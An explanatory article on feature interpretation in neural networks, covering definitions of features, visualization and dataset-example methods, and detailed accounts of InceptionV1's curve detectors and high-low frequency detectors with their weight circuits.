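# Features learned by InceptionV1 and by large language models, and what they show about how networks represent data

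## What a feature is and how researchers look for one

In research on artificial neural networks, a feature is a property of the input that a trained network represents internally, such as a curved edge in a photograph or a mention of San Francisco in a sentence. Researchers study features as part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Much of the detailed evidence about features comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier, and from the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

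Unit 379 in one of InceptionV1's layers responds to arcs. Its output is highest when a patch of the image contains an arc at one particular angle, and falls to zero as the arc turns away from that angle. Colour and brightness make little difference. Nobody designed the unit to detect curves. InceptionV1's developers trained the network to name the objects in photographs, and the names ("Siberian husky", "Eskimo dog") have nothing to do with curves. Cammarata and colleagues (2020) write in *Curve detectors* that "somehow curve detectors fell out of gradient descent", the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors.

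Calling a unit in InceptionV1 a curve detector may be a claim that the network uses it to compute where the curves are, then builds circles and other shapes from the result. It may also be just a convenient name for a unit whose strongest responses happen to include curves. According to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), many researchers took meaningful units almost for granted, while others suspected that networks rely mainly on texture and local patterns, and that people had misread the units that seemed meaningful.

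### Two kinds of network

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, under the name GoogLeNet, as an entry to that year's ImageNet competition. The task was to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 classes. The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through 22 layers of adjustable weights.

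InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each layer holds a grid of positions laid over the image, with a list of numbers at every position. The layers are named, in order, conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, and then mixed3a to mixed5b. The first has a 112 by 112 grid with 64 numbers at each position. In later layers the grid is smaller and the list is longer. Mixed3b, which contains unit 379, has a 28 by 28 grid with 480 numbers at each position, and mixed5b, the last layer of this kind, has a 7 by 7 grid with 1,024. The network then averages each of the 1,024 numbers over the grid and converts the averages into a score for each class.

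Each entry in the list is a channel, which applies the same set of weights at every position. It multiplies the numbers in a small window of the previous layer by those weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Unit 379 therefore produces 784 values per image, one for each position in the 28 by 28 grid. The "mixed" layers use windows of several sizes in parallel and join the results. In mixed3b, 128 channels come from windows of a single position, 192 from windows three positions wide, 96 from windows five wide, and 64 from a branch that takes local maxima.

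In his 2020 slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the network has about 10,000 such units. His team understood roughly 3,000 of them "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. The well-known examples therefore come disproportionately from the part of the network that is easiest to understand.

Language models use a different design, the transformer. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this list as a communication channel, the residual stream, which runs through the whole model. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. If h is the stream for one token before a block of layers, the block computes

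h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where the attention layer also draws on the streams of other tokens, and so moves information from one token to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It spreads the stream's numbers over a wider set of neurons, typically four times as many, applies ReLU or a similar function to each, and projects the result back down. After the last block the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token, and predicting that token is what developers first train it to do.

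### Activation vectors, neurons and directions

An activation vector is the list of numbers a layer produces for one input at one image position or token. In InceptionV1's mixed3b layer, it has 480 entries. A neuron is one entry in that vector, so in InceptionV1 a neuron is a channel.

A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Researchers measure how strongly an input activates a direction by multiplying each neuron's activation by its weight and adding the products (the dot product). For example, if a layer's three neurons have activations (2, 0, 1) and the direction has weights (0.6, 0, 0.8), the strength is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. A single neuron is also a direction, because the weights (1, 0, 0) give the first neuron's activation.

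Much of the field assumes that networks store features this way. In the notation of Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, the activation vector for an input x is a sum,

a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …

where each φ is the direction for one feature and each f measures how far that feature is present. The map from the image or text to f can be as complicated as one likes. Only the last step, from features to activations, is simple addition.

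The dot product of a layer's activations with a feature's direction gives the feature's exact strength only if that direction is perpendicular to all the others. Suppose feature A has direction (1, 0) and feature B has direction (0.6, 0.8), and the input contains B at strength 2 and no A. The activation vector is (1.2, 1.6), so the dot product with A's direction gives 1.2 when it should be 0. With two features and two neurons, a later layer can remove this error by using the weights (1, −0.75) instead. When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition, no choice of weights can remove all such errors.

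The directions worth examining depend on the layer. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which encourages features to line up with the coordinates. The residual stream has no such step, so one could rotate it, rotate the weights that read from it and write to it to match, and change its coordinates without changing the model's behavior. The paper therefore usually reserves the word "neuron" for places like InceptionV1's channels and the inside of an MLP. It makes sense to study InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, but researchers need another way to choose directions in a residual stream.

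### What counts as a feature

Researchers don't agree on what "feature" means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things it can refer to, which are a neuron, a direction, a node in a circuit (a set of connected features and the weights between them), or an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) see a more basic confusion, because "feature" sometimes means a part of the network and sometimes a property of the input. Philosophers have long distinguished the two as the vehicle of a representation and its content. Asking what a language model represents is therefore different from asking whether single neurons or combinations of them represent it. The least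 confusing usage is to call the property of the input the feature, so that a curve in an image, for example, is a feature that a neuron or direction represents.

That doesn't settle which properties count as features, and *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three answers. The broadest counts any function of the input. The glossary of *Zoom In* had earlier given a similar definition, with a separate entry for "meaningful" features, which respond to something that can be put into words. Under the broadest definition, "cat" and "car" are features, but so are "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which look like mixtures of features. The definition gives no way to tell the two kinds apart, and it doesn't account for the impression that the same properties reliably appear across networks.

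The definition could be limited to properties that people understand. That would exclude the mixtures, but it would make human vocabulary the standard. If AlphaFold, DeepMind's network for predicting the shapes of proteins, relied on a chemical structure that no chemist yet understood, the definition would rule it out. Even so, the restriction is hard to avoid. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, allows for concepts that have no natural human description, but then introduces features as representations of human-interpretable concepts.

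Elhage and colleagues' working definition of a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curves qualify because curve neurons appear repeatedly in vision models. An unnamed chemical structure could also qualify. Elhage and colleagues concede that the definition is slightly circular, since it uses what networks represent to define what they represent. It is also hard to apply where it matters most, to properties that appear only in neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Calling such a property a feature means predicting that a larger network would dedicate a neuron to it, and nobody may ever have trained that network.

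Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Researchers can test whether a structure in a given network meets this definition, but more than one structure may meet it for the same concept. In their survey's example, a single direction in the residual stream can push a model towards or away from refusing requests, and other structures in other layers may do so too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) similarly objects that the features found by sparse autoencoders are not the only way to break up a model's activity. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true decomposition, just as biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells and molecules without any one level being the real one. If they are right, a feature can affect what a network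 does even though other, equally accurate descriptions of the network leave it out.

### How the basic methods work

Feature visualization starts with a trained network, a chosen neuron and an image of random noise. A program calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the neuron's activation, changes all the pixels accordingly, and repeats. Without further constraints, this produces fine-grained static that strongly activates the neuron but doesn't look like anything in a photograph. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a tutorial article in the online journal Distill, describes the usual remedies: penalizing the static, shifting and rotating the image at random between steps, or guiding the search with a learned model of what real images look like. Using a learned model gives the most lifelike pictures, but they are the least reliable as evidence about the neuron because a detail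 may come from the image model instead.

The method gives evidence about what causes a neuron to fire because, as Olah and colleagues stress, everything in the finished picture is there because it made the neuron fire more. But one picture can mislead. For neuron 143 in layer mixed4a, the basic procedure produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, eyes included. When the researchers generated several pictures at once and rewarded them for differing from one another, some had no eyes and showed mostly the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the neuron also suggested that it responds mainly to fur-like texture. One showed a spoon with much the same texture and colour as dog fur.

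An interpretable picture is also weaker evidence of a feature than it seems. *Feature Visualization* reports that randomly chosen directions often produce interpretable pictures too, though less often than neurons do.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* how to make a network's visualizations misleading. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1, including a classifier that separates photographs from the synthetic images that arise during visualization. A manipulated unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed a donut or the Mona Lisa. Doing this to the whole final layer lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also found that unmodified networks process visualizations along largely different paths from natural images, which is more worrying for ordinary use because few people will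 encounter a manipulated network. A visualization shows what drives a neuron to extreme activation, so researchers need separate evidence of how the neuron responds to photographs.

To study a neuron through dataset examples, researchers run a large set of real images through the network, record the neuron's activation on each, and look at the images that score highest or, better, at a sample from every level of activation. This can reveal a second, unrelated kind of input that a visualization missed, but it can't show which part of an image activates the neuron and which parts just tend to appear with it. Many of the images that most excite unit 379 show clocks, so someone with only those images might call it a clock detector. In Olah's example, neuron 409 in mixed4b fires for photographs of dogs, which could mean that it detects dog heads, snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. The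 visualization shows snout, eyes and fur in a definite arrangement, which favours the dog-head explanation.

The same procedure works for language models, with passages of text in place of images. Visualization works poorly, because it relies on small changes to the input, such as brightening a pixel slightly, and a word can't be changed by such a small amount.

Synthetic stimuli are images that researchers draw themselves. Photographs seldom contain clean arcs and never come with a label giving the radius, so Cammarata and colleagues rendered curves of every orientation and many curvatures, fed them to the network and recorded the responses as a heat map. Drawing the images lets researchers show curves without the objects that contain them, such as clocks, and vary colour or thickness while everything else stays fixed. However, nobody can draw all possible shapes, so a neuron might also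 respond to one that no one thought to try.

A tuning curve plots a neuron's response as one property of the stimulus changes, usually its orientation. Neuroscientists have long used tuning curves to study cells in the visual system. The stimulus can be synthetic, or a photograph that the researcher rotates a few degrees at a time. The curve shows which value produces the strongest response and how sharply the response falls off around it. Plotting several neurons together shows whether they divide the full range of angles among them. Each curve describes the response to only the property that was varied, so a neuron with a clear peak for orientation may also depend on something the experimenter held constant.

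### Testing whether a feature is the network's own

All four procedures relate a neuron to its input. A neuron could pass all four and correlate with curves even if nothing later in the network depends on it. To argue that the network uses a feature, researchers can check whether several methods find it, whether later layers use it, whether changing it changes the network's behaviour as predicted, and whether it recurs in other networks. Most of these checks already appear in *Zoom In*, which gives seven arguments for the curve detectors and recommends them as a toolkit for other features.

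Agreement between methods counts as evidence because the methods fail in different ways. Photographs of clocks may not show whether a feature responds to clocks or to curves, but drawn arcs can, because they contain curves without clocks. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish sensitivity from specificity, and the methods should agree on both. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is sensitive if it responds to the bridge under all its descriptions, in any language, and specific if it does not respond as strongly to every famous landmark. A sceptic could still doubt that a feature with both properties represents the bridge. Any system that predicts its data well will contain quantities that correlate with things in the world, and even an exact correlation does not establish that the system uses the quantity to represent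 anything.

Researchers can tell from the weights whether later layers use a feature. If unit 379 detects curves, then neurons in the next layer that respond to circles or spirals should have strong positive weights from it, at the positions where an arc of that angle would lie. The weights coming into the unit should also form a method for detecting curves. Nobody chose the weights to look sensible, so a match is unlikely to be an accident. This evidence is harder to gather when neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues note that a connection between two neurons with five meanings each is in effect 25 connections, which no one can consider separately.

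Changing a feature gives more direct evidence, provided that researchers predict the effect beforehand. Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks from InceptionV1 caused it to misclassify animals that faced right. In language models, researchers usually intervene by steering, which means setting a feature's strength by hand while the model runs. When researchers at Anthropic held the Golden Gate Bridge feature of their model Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum, the model's responses identified it as the bridge. This shows that the feature can drive the output, and Beckmann and Queloz take it as proof of a causal role. But the feature never reaches that strength when the model runs normally, so the result is less informative about what the feature does at ordinary strength, and removing a feature is often more informative.

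A feature that recurs across networks is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, though a feature found in only one network may still play a real part in how that network works. In 2020, Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors in four vision networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network). They also found some of the same low-level features in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal. Even a close correlation between neurons in different networks doesn't show that they represent the same thing. For example, a detector of fur texture would correlate closely with a detector of dogs' bodies.

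## Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 contains ten neurons that respond to curves, including neuron 379. Each responds most strongly to arcs at its own orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels, in an image 224 pixels wide. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, says they are probably the best characterised neurons in the network.

Cammarata and colleagues chose to study curve detectors for practical reasons. Curves are easy to draw on a computer, so the researchers could make as many test images as they needed. The detectors are in mixed3b, only a few layers from the pixels, so it is possible to trace every chain of weights back to the image. Curve detectors also fall between edge detectors, which almost all researchers accept, and detectors of ears or faces, which many doubted. The team expected the work to take a week, but it took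 months.

The count of ten depends on the definition of a curve detector. *Zoom In* excludes neurons that respond to shapes made of curves, such as circles, spirals and S-shapes, and neurons that respond to straight lines or sharp corners.

### Four claims about ten neurons

Researchers can show fairly easily that when neuron 379 fires strongly, the image nearly always contains a curve. Calling the neuron a curve detector usually implies more, and Cammarata and colleagues separated four further claims. Causality means that the curve itself makes the neuron fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves, such as a clock face. Generality means that the neuron responds to curves of many kinds, whatever their radius, colour, brightness or texture. Purity means that the neuron has no second, unrelated function. Researchers call a neuron with several unrelated functions polysemantic.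 The family claim is that all ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing and together cover every orientation.

A neuron can satisfy some of these and fail others. For example, one that responded to every sort of curve and also to cat faces would satisfy causality and generality but fail purity. The seven arguments in *Zoom In* therefore address different questions. Four use optimized images, photographs, drawn curves and rotated photographs to test what makes the neurons fire. The other three use the weights to examine how the network builds the curve neurons, how later layers use them, and whether a person who understands the design can write a working copy.

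### How neuron 379 responds to images

Images optimized to activate the curve neurons always show curves. This remained true when the researchers also rewarded differences between the images, a method that had revealed neuron 143 in mixed4a to be mainly a fur detector. If neuron 379 responded equally strongly to something other than curves, some of these images should have shown it, but the method could still miss a weaker second response.

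The pictures contain two details besides the arc. The colours on either side of it are opposites, because the neuron responds more when the colour changes across the curve. Short lines also stick out from both sides of the arc at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues call this combing and suggest several explanations, none clearly better than the others. Combing may reflect the lines found on many curved manufactured objects, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock. The lines might also help the network detect fur, or be a by-product of how early layers distinguish a single line from a repeating texture. Networks trained on photographs of places show combing too, which makes the many dogs in ImageNet a less likely cause. Perpendicular lines increase the neuron's activation only slightly, so they hardly amount to a second function, but one wouldn't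 expect them from the ordinary idea of a curve.

To find out how the neuron behaves on ordinary images, the researchers recorded its total before the ReLU step. The average was about −200, and the total was positive in only 11% of cases. Among the positive values, larger ones became exponentially rarer. The researchers then sampled photographs from every level:

- The highest totals came from curves much like the one in the optimized images.
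- Weakly positive totals came from flawed curves, for example ones that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle.
- Totals near zero came mostly from straight lines or from images with no arc, though some of these images had a curve about 45 degrees off.
- The most negative totals came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's own orientation.

A curve at the wrong angle therefore suppresses the neuron more than no curve at all.

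Knowing how strongly an image activates the neuron may bias a person towards seeing a curve in it, so Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images without seeing the activations. The sample included a fixed number of images from each range of activation, so that strong activations were as well represented as weak ones. He labelled an image "curve" if it had a curve at about the right orientation across most of its width, "imperfect curve" if the curve had a significant defect, "opposing" if the curve was more than 45 degrees off, and "unrelated" if there was no curve. When the team compared his labels with the activations, the groups separated cleanly.

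Many images outside the two curve groups still activated the neuron. To find out why, the researchers used a form of attribution. They multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer, mixed3a, by its weight into neuron 379. The products show how much each earlier neuron added to or subtracted from the total, and feature visualization can turn them into a picture. In images with clocks and other objects, the technique traced the response to the objects' curves, which supports the causality claim. It also revealed faint curves in many of the images where Cammarata had found none. After looking at hundreds of images, he had begun to see afterimages, which made faint curves hard to identify. The team suggested that the neuron outperforms people in these cases.

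That suggestion needs some caution because mixed3a has curve neurons of its own. The attribution picture shows what those neurons respond to, so it will contain curves whenever they drove the response, whether or not a rested person would find a curve in the photograph.

### Why the team did not simply count cases

The balanced sample made strong activations look far more common than they are. When the researchers weighted the groups by how often each level of activation occurs in ImageNet, the strong activations became too rare to see on the chart. Most of the time the neuron doesn't fire, and when it does, it usually fires very weakly. Most of the images that counted as curves also activated the neuron weakly or not at all.

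The team attributed this partly to labelling errors, though at face value it would mean that the neuron misses most curves. The neuron is inactive in so many cases that even a small rate of labelling errors among them produces more mistaken labels than there are clear curves. For the same reason, the team did not report precision and recall, the usual measures of false alarms and misses.

Counting cases also treats a barely positive activation the same as a very strong one. Later layers multiply the neuron's activation by their weights, so strong activations affect them more. Cammarata and colleagues therefore used contribution to expected value, which multiplies each activation x by its probability p(x). If a neuron fires 990 times at strength 10 and 10 times at strength 1,000, the strong activations are 1% of the cases but contribute 10,000 of the 19,900 total, or about half.

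By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of neuron 379's output. The team considers the measure conservative, because some later operations keep only the largest value in an area, which gives strong activations still more influence. The other 45% comes from images in which a careful observer found no suitable curve. The team attributes this to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. That explanation may well be right, but it is the weakest part of the case for purity.

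### Drawn curves and angles

The team tested generality mainly with drawings. The most effective drawn curves activated neuron 379 up to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet, and they had the same orientation and curvature as the optimized images. The neuron's activations don't follow a bell curve, so 24 standard deviations is less extreme than it would be for human height, but a few plain strokes still activate the neuron far beyond its usual range.

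On a heat map with orientation along one axis and curvature along the other, a curve detector's strong responses form a triangle. Tight curves activate the neuron over a wider range of orientations than flat ones do, because a tight arc turns through more directions, and a full circle contains all of them. The neuron also responds to curves with a wide range of radii. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) gives a possible reason from another network, where a circle-detecting neuron's response depended on the same weights for arcs of any size at a given rotation, but on different weights for arcs at different rotations.

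Neuron 379 responds partially even to straight edges, which are in effect curves of infinite radius. It might therefore be responding to any shape with edges in roughly the right direction. Cammarata and colleagues tested this with angles made of two straight lines. An angle activated the neuron when either line ran along a tangent of the curve that the neuron responds to best. The response was strongest when both lines did, which is also when the angle looks most like that curve. The researchers then gradually rounded the corner, and each rounder version produced a higher peak response.

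These results suggest that the neuron detects curves rather than edges in general, but they also show that it doesn't sharply separate curves from other shapes. It computes how closely a shape matches an arc, and corners and edges match to some degree.

The heat maps also contain thin streaks, where a change in orientation or curvature too small for a person to notice shifts the activation by several standard deviations. Other families of neurons are fragile in the same way, some as early as conv2d1, the second layer. Cammarata and colleagues found these weak points by varying only orientation and curvature, and they suspected that changing pixels in other ways would reveal worse ones. Neuron 379 follows curvature well on a coarse scale but erratically on a fine one, so "responds to curves" is an incomplete definition of what it does.

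The neurons work well enough on photographs that the team built a prototype that uses them to trace curves. It separated lines and curves clearly, but drew unwanted perpendicular strokes because of combing. The team did not claim that it could compete with algorithms designed to trace curves.

### Ten orientations, with gaps

To test the family claim, the researchers rotated photographs that activate one of the ten neurons and plotted tuning curves for all ten together. Each neuron's response rose and fell smoothly around one orientation, and as one neuron's response faded, the next one's grew. If the ten neurons merely happened to respond to curved things, we would not expect photographs chosen for one of them to activate the rest in order.

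Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe the pattern with a term from mathematics. A function f is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every transformation g in some set. Here x is the image, f(x) is the list of ten curve activations at one position, and g is a rotation about that position. On the left, g rotates the image and the network then computes the activations. On the right, the network computes them from the original image, and g then moves each activation along the list to the neuron for the new angle. With ten evenly spaced neurons, one step along the list would be a rotation of 36 degrees.

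The real neurons satisfy the equation only approximately because they are unevenly spaced. Cammarata and colleagues write that the ten span all orientations, but their plot has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. This is partly because mixed3b also contains double-curve neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles and help fill the gaps. These neurons fit awkwardly into a family of rotated copies, because rotating a single curve cannot produce a pair.

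Later methods suggest that the gaps are in the set of neurons more than in what the network represents. Gorton used a sparse autoencoder to find directions that fill several of the gaps, and Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the neurons all read from one continuous curve structure and cover it only coarsely. If so, InceptionV1 represents the orientation of curves, but the division into ten detectors comes partly from examining one neuron at a time. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a similar division in a vision transformer, where curve-detecting directions together cover all angles.

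### How the network computes a curve

Detecting curves in natural images is hard, and Cammarata and colleagues consider it arguably unsolved in classical computer vision. InceptionV1 builds its curve neurons over five layers.

Many neurons in the first layer, conv2d0, are Gabor filters, which respond to a short edge at one angle. Each filter's weights form parallel stripes, alternately positive and negative, so the weighted sum of its inputs is high when a boundary between light and dark lies along the stripes. These filters usually come in pairs with opposite signs. If one responds to an edge with light on the left and dark on the right, its partner responds to the reverse.

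The second layer, conv2d1, combines both filters in a pair with others at similar angles. The resulting neurons, called complex Gabors, respond to an edge at their angle whichever side is darker, and are less sensitive to its exact position. The curve neurons' tolerance of brightness changes probably begins in this layer.

In conv2d2, windows three positions wide combine these edges into longer shapes. About a quarter of the neurons respond to lines, and others respond to tiny curves. Some of the curve neurons respond best to several nested arcs of increasing radius, and Cammarata and colleagues believe these neurons help later ones tolerate a wide range of radii. Others respond to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it, and contribute to combing in later layers.

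Mixed3a has neurons that detect single arcs, called early curves. They resemble the ten curve neurons in mixed3b, except that they also respond weakly to arcs turned by 180 degrees, a flaw the researchers call an echo. The tiny curve neurons in conv2d2 also have echoes.

The full curve neurons in mixed3b combine early curves and lines. According to Gorton, earlier research found these neurons concentrated in the branch with 5×5 windows, which has only a fifth of the layer's channels. In this branch, 25 weights connect each early curve neuron to each full curve neuron, one for each position in the window.

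If the early neuron and the full curve neuron have the same orientation, the positive weights among the 25 form an arc, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. The positive weights mark the places where short arcs would lie tangent to the full curve if the window contained it, so each early neuron that fires in one of those places raises the total. If the early neuron's orientation is slightly different, its weights are often stronger towards the end of the arc where it fits better. If its orientation is opposite, the weights along the arc are negative. The whole pattern rotates with the full curve neuron's orientation.

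A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows what the negative weights achieve. Suppose that five positions matter, that the weight at each is +1 for early neurons of the same orientation and −1 for those of the opposite orientation, and that the neuron's constant is −1. A matching arc activates the same-orientation neurons at strength 1 and, through the echo, the opposite ones at 0.3. The total is

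5 × 1 − 5 × 0.3 − 1 = 2.5

An arc turned by 180 degrees reverses the two strengths:

5 × 0.3 − 5 × 1 − 1 = −4.5

ReLU turns this into zero. Without the negative weights, the second total would be 5 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.5, and the echo would pass into mixed3b. The same inhibition explains why photographs of wrongly oriented curves gave neuron 379 its most negative totals. The researchers had measured those totals without using the weights, so the agreement is good evidence that they interpreted the weights correctly.

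The picture is clean partly because of how the neurons were chosen. To illustrate the circuit, Olah and colleagues picked four curve neurons 90 degrees apart because their weights were tidy and their spacing even. Researchers also have to calculate the 25 weights, because the network connects the layers in two steps. It first compresses the channels of mixed3a into a smaller number and applies ReLU, then uses windows five positions wide. Researchers multiply the weights from the two steps together, which ignores the ReLU between them.

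A full curve neuron also has many smaller weights from other neurons, and nobody has worked out what these weights do. They matter most for purity, since a rare second function could depend on them. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues accept that their seven arguments don't fully exclude a second function, but conclude that any other stimulus that activates the curve neurons must be rare or activate them more weakly.

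### What later layers do with the curve neurons

Neurons that respond to circles receive positive weights from curve neurons, each at the place where its arc would lie on the circle. A different arrangement produces a neuron called an evolute detector, which responds to curves facing away from the centre. The same pattern of weights recurs at several sizes. Tiny curves in conv2d2 feed a small circle neuron in mixed3a, early curves in mixed3a feed a medium evolute neuron in mixed3b, and full curves in mixed3b feed large circle and evolute neurons in mixed4a.

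The curve interpretation predicts both these connections and their positions. The weights don't show how much InceptionV1's final label depends on these shapes.

By mixed4a, shapes are harder to distinguish from objects. When researchers tested neuron 406 in that layer with drawn curves, it seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also had puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs explained these responses, since the neuron responds to the tops of cups and pans viewed from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues think it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, and they count it among the cases where interpretation is partly a matter of judgement.

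From drawings alone, neuron 406 could easily have been mistaken for a slightly impure curve detector. Neuron 379 differs because it has no such extra peaks and its photographs include many kinds of object. But drawings alone could not have shown whether either neuron belongs to the curve family.

### A hand-written copy

If the researchers have understood the circuit, they should be able to build one themselves. Olah's slides describe a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, leading up to curve detectors. The weights came from an understanding of the circuit's design and were not copied from InceptionV1. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares the hand-built circuit with the original.

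The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, far too many to choose one at a time. But rotating the weights for a curve at one angle gives the weights for the other angles, and the same applies to the lines and edges in earlier layers. This symmetry reduces the amount that needs explaining by a factor of about 50.

The researchers showed both networks the same drawn curves. The copy's neurons respond in approximately the same way as InceptionV1's across a range of radii and orientations. However, the copy is less robust and doesn't handle variations in colour and texture as InceptionV1 does.

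An account of a circuit can sound convincing and still omit something essential, but a network built from such an account would fail to detect curves. The copy detects them, so edges, lines, early curves and inhibition between opposite orientations are enough for the basic task. They are evidently not enough for everything the original neurons do, because the copy is weak on coloured and textured curves. The work behind *Curve Circuits* also traced how shape neurons in successive layers use increasingly sophisticated neurons for texture and colour, and the copy's weakness suggests that this part of the circuit matters too.

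## High-low frequency detectors and other families in the early layers

Fifteen neurons in mixed3a, the layer before the one containing the ten curve neurons, each respond when one side of a small patch of the image contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) describes them in detail. Spatial frequency is the rate at which light and dark alternate across an image, so feathers in sharp focus have a high frequency and a blurred background has a low one. These neurons are a better test than curve neurons of whether researchers can explain features they did not anticipate, because their function is harder to guess. If researchers could explain only the features they had thought of beforehand, their findings would reflect their own expectations more than the network.

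Olah and colleagues write in *Zoom In* that the neurons confused them at first, but that the explanation turned out to be simple.

*Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* (Entezari and Bair, 2019) described similar units a few months before *Zoom In*. The study started from recordings in macaque monkeys, where some neurons in the visual cortex respond more to blurred shapes than to sharp ones. Entezari and Bair showed the image classifier AlexNet 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur. This test missed most of the relevant units because blurring a whole shape blurs both sides of the patch. They then inspected all 256 units in AlexNet's second convolutional layer by eye and judged that 36 responded mainly to a boundary between a blurred region and a detailed one. They and the InceptionV1 team began with different questions and arrived at nearly the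 same description, so it is less likely that either invented it.

### What activates the neurons

Images optimized to activate the fifteen neurons show a fine pattern on one side and a smooth area on the other. Every image for neuron 136 kept this contrast in frequency even when the researchers rewarded differences between the images. The fine patterns are always green and magenta, possibly because some of the earlier neurons that detect fine texture also respond slightly to those colours.

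In the ImageNet crops that activate neuron 136 most, the high-frequency side is often an in-focus object, such as a microphone's lattice or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, against a blurred background. Other crops have no blurred background, including one of an MP3 player's brushed metal beside its shiny screen and one of a watermark's text. Schubert and colleagues distinguish the neuron from an object boundary detector because it can also fire where the frequency changes within a single object.

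These crops are weaker evidence than the photographs covering every activation level of curve neuron 379, because they come only from the top of neuron 136's activation range, where a neuron usually looks most consistent.

For the synthetic test, the researchers drew images with a fine pattern on one half and a coarse pattern on the other. They rotated the images, and also changed the ratio between the two frequencies to check that a neuron's preferred angle didn't depend on one particular pair of patterns. Each of the fifteen neurons responded to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered the full 360 degrees.

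### Two ingredients, arranged at different angles

A network could build a high-low frequency detector in at least two ways. It could combine earlier neurons that already respond to a change of texture in a particular direction, much as the curve neurons combine early curves. Or it could combine neurons that respond to fine or smooth texture at any angle, with fine on one side and smooth on the other, so that the direction would come entirely from the arrangement.

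The weights support the second explanation. Most of the strong weights from conv2d2 into neuron 110 follow one of two patterns. Some conv2d2 neurons excite it from the left of the window and inhibit it from the right, and others do the reverse. Every high-low frequency detector has the same two groups of input neurons, with their weights arranged at a different angle for each detector.

To check that the groups were real, Schubert and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few simple patterns. In this case, the weight from earlier neuron i at position p to detector d becomes

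W_d(i, p) ≈ h(i) × A_d(p) + l(i) × B_d(p)

All the detectors use the same lists h and l, which give each earlier neuron's share in the two groups. Each detector has its own maps A and B, which give the spatial arrangement. The shares cannot be negative, so all the neurons in a group contribute with the same sign, but the maps can contain both positive and negative values.

Images optimized for the high-frequency factor, h, show generic fine texture, while those for the low-frequency factor, l, show generic smooth texture. The researchers then tested both factors on textures of a single frequency, drawn at different angles. Rotation had little effect on the responses, and each factor responded to the predicted end of the frequency range. Both factors are combinations of neurons, with the five largest shares ranging from 0.93 to 0.55 in h and from 0.44 to 0.34 in l. An inventory of individual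 neurons would therefore miss both factors, although the detectors built from them are individual neurons.

A small example with invented weights shows how the arrangement sets the angle. Take a window three positions wide and three high, and a detector for fine detail on the left. Its weights from the high-frequency factor, row by row, are (1, 0, −1), (2, 0, −2) and (1, 0, −1). Its weights from the low-frequency factor are the same with the signs reversed. If the left column of the image patch is finely textured and the right column is smooth, each factor is active at strength 1 in its own column, and the total is

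(1 + 2 + 1) + (1 + 2 + 1) = 8

Now turn the patch a quarter turn clockwise, so that the fine detail runs along the top and the smooth area along the bottom. The total becomes

(1 + 0 − 1) + (−1 + 0 + 1) = 0

Turning the weights by the same amount gives another member of the family, with rows (1, 2, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, −2, −1), and the total is 8 again. Fine texture across the whole window gives either detector a total of zero because the positive and negative weights cancel. Schubert and colleagues noticed a similar 1–2–1 pattern in the real weights and compared it to the Sobel filter, a standard tool for finding edges in images.

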